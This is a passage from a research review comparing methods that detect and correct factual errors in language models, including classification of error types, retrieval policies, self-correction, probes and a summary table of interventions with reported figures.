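To classify a wrong answer, the researchers asked the model the question again in up to 30 wordings. They tried each wording with three instructions, such as one to output only the answer, and five settings for choosing tokens, for up to 450 combinations.

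- The error is recoverable if any combination produces the right answer.
- It counts as expressed uncertainty if none produces the right answer but at least one produces an admission of doubt.
- It is persistent if every answer is wrong and confident.

They then labelled the errors again after adding an instruction that invited the model to answer "I don't know". The methods under test received only the original question both times. The table gives the share of errors in each class and the average results for the methods that rely on uncertainty.

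| Measure | Recoverable | Persistent | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, first labelling | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Share of errors, "I don't know" allowed | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Missed by detectors, first labelling | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Missed by detectors, "I don't know" allowed | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, of those detected, first labelling | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
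| Corrected, of those detected, "I don't know" allowed | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The correction rates cover only errors that a method had detected. Multiplying the average detection and correction rates suggests that these methods fixed about 19% of all recoverable errors and under 3% of persistent ones, which together is roughly one in eight wrong answers. Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they detected, while those that act during generation or check the finished answer corrected almost none.

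Allowing models to answer "I don't know" moved most persistent errors into the uncertain class, so the models could express doubt about many facts they got wrong. But one "I don't know" among hundreds of attempts was enough to change the label, so the result doesn't show that the models would usually decline to answer, or how many correct answers they would withhold. The models never expressed doubt about the remaining 4%, and detectors missed half of those errors.

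Kim and colleagues also conclude that detectors respond mainly to expressed uncertainty. After the second labelling, detectors gave that class an average suspicion score of 0.57, compared with 0.42 for each of the other two. However, most errors in that class were confident wrong answers to the original question, which a detector should flag.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues call recoverable errors "semantic illusions" and persistent ones "confabulations", borrowing the clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory. But Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for errors that vary between samples.

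The same error can count as a confabulation under one meaning of the word but not the other. If a model names the right target of sotorasib only some of the time, its wrong answers are confabulations in the older sense but recoverable errors under the newer scheme. So a claim that a method "detects confabulations" is ambiguous unless the paper defines the word.

### How much the comparison can establish

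The main weakness is that each group has few methods: two act during generation, two check the finished answer and three add outside knowledge. Results also varied widely within groups. The 50.4% average for missed persistent errors has a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points across methods.

The 20% figure is a poor guide to what a search engine can do, because none of the three outside-knowledge methods is ordinary web search. One gives a small model evidence from a larger one, one comes from a study of editing the facts stored in a model, and one comes from a study of answers that miss the user's intent. By Fan and colleagues' figures, web search removed almost nine in ten of gpt-5-thinking's errors on SimpleQA, one of the two question sets used here.

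The labels depend on how many wordings the researchers try. More wordings can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so the persistent share is an upper limit on what the model can't recall. The labels changed little after about ten wordings. Lucky guesses could also make some errors look recoverable, since a model that guesses a year or a country hundreds of times may eventually get it right.

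The term "recoverable" is also too optimistic. For the typical recoverable error, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the 30 wordings and Llama on 13%. Kim and colleagues recommend trying other wordings before adding outside knowledge. This is sensible for researchers who have an answer key, but an operator without one would get perhaps one or two right answers in ten and have no way to identify them.

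A critic could object that the main result is circular, because methods that reword a question are bound to fail on errors that no rewording fixes. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the other wordings or the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything, such as those that compare layers or use internal states. This answers only part of the objection. Questions that a model gets wrong in hundreds of attempts are harder for it, so almost any method that adds no information should do worse on them. The success of outside knowledge is more informative, because the labels did not guarantee it.

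The study's measures cover only questions the model first got wrong. They don't show how many correct answers each method made wrong, which also matters to users.

### Missing facts and failures of recall

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024), a second paper that year from the team behind the WACK test sets, gives cleaner evidence that missing knowledge limits simple fixes. The team tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted an answer as known if the model got it right in all six attempts under a neutral prompt, and as unknown if it never did. They then changed the prompt to induce errors on known questions. Even a plain request for factual answers made the models get 4% to 12% of these questions wrong.

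Instructing the model to be factual despite any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of errors on questions whose answers it knew, but only 0.8% to 3.2% on questions whose answers it didn't know. A separate test determined what the model knew, so the objection about circularity is weaker here. But Simhi and colleagues left out questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time, and the typical recoverable error in the newer study is on such a question.

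Large models may have far fewer gaps. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing answer and asked it to continue, or asked a question in that context. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two in the fact's original direction (where Oasis played their first show) and two in reverse (which band played its first show at that venue).

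GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed the recall test on between a quarter and a third. Part of this gap arises because a model passed the storage test if it succeeded at either task, but passed the recall test only if it got all four questions right. The facts came from an encyclopedia that developers almost certainly train on, so the result doesn't apply to last week's news or a company's private records.

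Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that reasoning models could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. It helped most with obscure subjects and reversed questions. It improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for facts from the least-visited pages and 11.3 points for those from the most-visited. When a large model keeps getting a fact wrong, it may therefore have stored the fact but fail to recall it when asked an ordinary question.

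The smaller Gemma 3 models lacked many more facts. The 27-billion-parameter version had not stored 23% of them, and the 1-billion version had not stored 85%. The comparison of 14 methods used the 12-billion version, so the persistent errors in that comparison are probably due to missing knowledge more often than a frontier model's are.

Calderon and colleagues also found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 tests. This is compatible with some errors being recoverable, because the tests compared overall performance between two styles of question. If a new wording fixes ten errors and causes ten others, overall performance stays the same, but the ten it fixed still count as recoverable. Operators should therefore not expect one better wording to fix most recoverable errors.

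### Searching only when the model is unsure

Few studies compare methods using equal resources. Huang points out that a method that can revisit its mistakes has chances to correct them that a single-pass method lacks, and recommends comparing methods at the same amount of compute or the same coverage. Two studies of when to search come close by reporting both accuracy and resource use.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compares 35 ways of deciding when to search, all using Llama 3.1 8B and the same Wikipedia collection. The table gives accuracy for some of them, with the average number of calls to the model per question in brackets. Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA need several linked facts.

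| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6% (1.0) | 63.6% (1.0) | 31.8% (1.0) |
| Always search once | 49.6% (1.0) | 61.0% (1.0) | 37.4% (1.0) |
| Search if the model is unsure of any token | 50.6% (1.7) | 65.0% (1.2) | 37.6% (2.0) |
| FLARE, which searches when a draft contains an improbable word | 45.0% (3.1) | 64.8% (2.1) | 42.4% (3.9) |
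| IRCoT, which alternates searches and reasoning | 47.8% (2.7) | 60.8% (2.7) | 45.4% (4.4) |
| Rowen, which compares answers across languages and models | 49.4% (55.0) | 65.6% (53.4) | 44.4% (61.8) |

Each test had 500 questions, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance. On the simpler questions, checking token probabilities did about as well as a method that called the model more than 50 times. On linked questions, repeated searching beat a single search by eight points, which probably justifies three or four extra calls. Rowen made more calls than IRCoT but did no better.

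*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) ran a similar test on much stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5). The model first gave an answer and a confidence score. If the score was below a threshold, the software fetched up to five passages and asked again. The threshold was 0.9 for Claude and 1.0 for the others, so GPT-5.5 and Gemini avoided a search only when they reported complete certainty. The scores in the table measure word overlap with the reference answer, averaged over 3,000 questions per model.

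| Policy | Score | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Search on the same number of questions, chosen at random | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Search when unsure | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Better of the first two policies, chosen in hindsight | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

Searching when unsure scored highest of the policies an operator could use, but it used 28% more tokens than always searching. Its small lead of 0.016 may not come from better decisions about when to search, because on 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5.5 searched for every question under both policies and the scores still differed by 0.015.

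The benefit of search is clearer. Always searching significantly improved results in 11 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, though it lowered the average score for Gemini on two datasets and for Claude on one. The test probably understates the benefit, because the software ranked passages by shared words in collections of fewer than 18,000 passages each, a primitive setup by current standards.

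### Self-correction and detectors side by side

Comparisons of self-correction methods disagree. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on the same questions, about 100 per dataset, and averaged the results over many models. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 80.8% to 83.0% with Chain-of-Verification and to 85.5% with either Self-Refine or RARR. Simply asking the model to reason step by step gave 83.3%. Reflexion scored 69.5% without outside tools and 88.0% with them, which is good evidence that outside information matters more than having the model recheck its answer.

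The HotpotQA result probably measures reading more than recall. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered only 28.6% of HotpotQA questions correctly without documents, so an average of 80.8% suggests that the models were given the relevant text. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found almost no gain from up to ten rounds each of Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification for a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA or a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Neither study tested recall of obscure facts.

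Tan and colleagues used probes to detect the errors that semantic entropy missed, those a model repeats in all 15 samples. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on these errors. Adding a probe on a second model raised the range to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model doesn't have to be larger, but size helps. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, a probe on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen alone scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on the model that wrote the answers.

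This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that, among uncertainty-based methods, those using internal states were best at detecting persistent errors. But the two kinds of error are not identical, because a model may repeat the same wrong answer to one wording of a question and still answer correctly when someone rephrases it.

### The interventions compared

The figures below come from different models and tests, so they can't rank the interventions.

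| Intervention | What it changes | New information? | Access needed | Best evidence | Where evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The text the model reads | Yes, if the search finds it | Text and a search engine | OpenAI: wrong claims in gpt-5-thinking's biographies fell from 3.7% to 1.0% | Ordinary users' questions with search on and off |
| Revision against outside evidence | The finished draft | Yes, if the check finds it | Text and a trusted source | Masimov and colleagues: 38 of 59 detected errors corrected | True claims spoiled and errors missed |
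| Self-checking | The finished draft | No | Text | Dhuliawala and colleagues: wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68 | Factual recall in current models |
| Reasoning first | The text before the answer | No | A model that can reason at length | Calderon and colleagues: 40–65% of stored but unrecalled facts recovered | Facts outside Wikipedia, long answers |
| Context-aware decoding | Token scores | No, it gives more weight to the supplied passage | Token scores from two runs | Shi and colleagues: LLaMA 30B rose from 23.8% to 34.0% with real documents | Current models, and passages that may be false |
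| Layer contrast (DoLa) | Token scores | No | Predictions from inner layers | Chuang and colleagues: true and informative answers rose from 31.7% to 49.1% | Written answers by newer models |
| Steering | Internal states | No | Internal states and usually labelled examples | Inference-Time Intervention: joint score rose from 30.5% to 42.3%, against 31.2% for a random direction | Large models, long answers, comparison with good prompts |
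| Comparing samples | Nothing until the system acts | No | Text and several samples | Farquhar and colleagues: average AUROC of 0.79 | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Probes | Nothing until the system acts | No | Internal states and labelled answers | Obeso and colleagues: 72% of invented items caught in long answers, with 10% of correct ones flagged | New topics and frontier models |
| Deleting doubtful claims | The finished draft | No | Text and labelled examples | Mohri and Hashimoto: error-free biographies rose from about 25% to 80% | Useful content lost, and questions unlike the examples |
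| Permission to abstain | The decision to answer | No | Text | Ebrahimzadeh and Salili: GPT-5 mini avoided fabrication in 89.8% of cases, up from 74.1% | Needless refusals in ordinary use |
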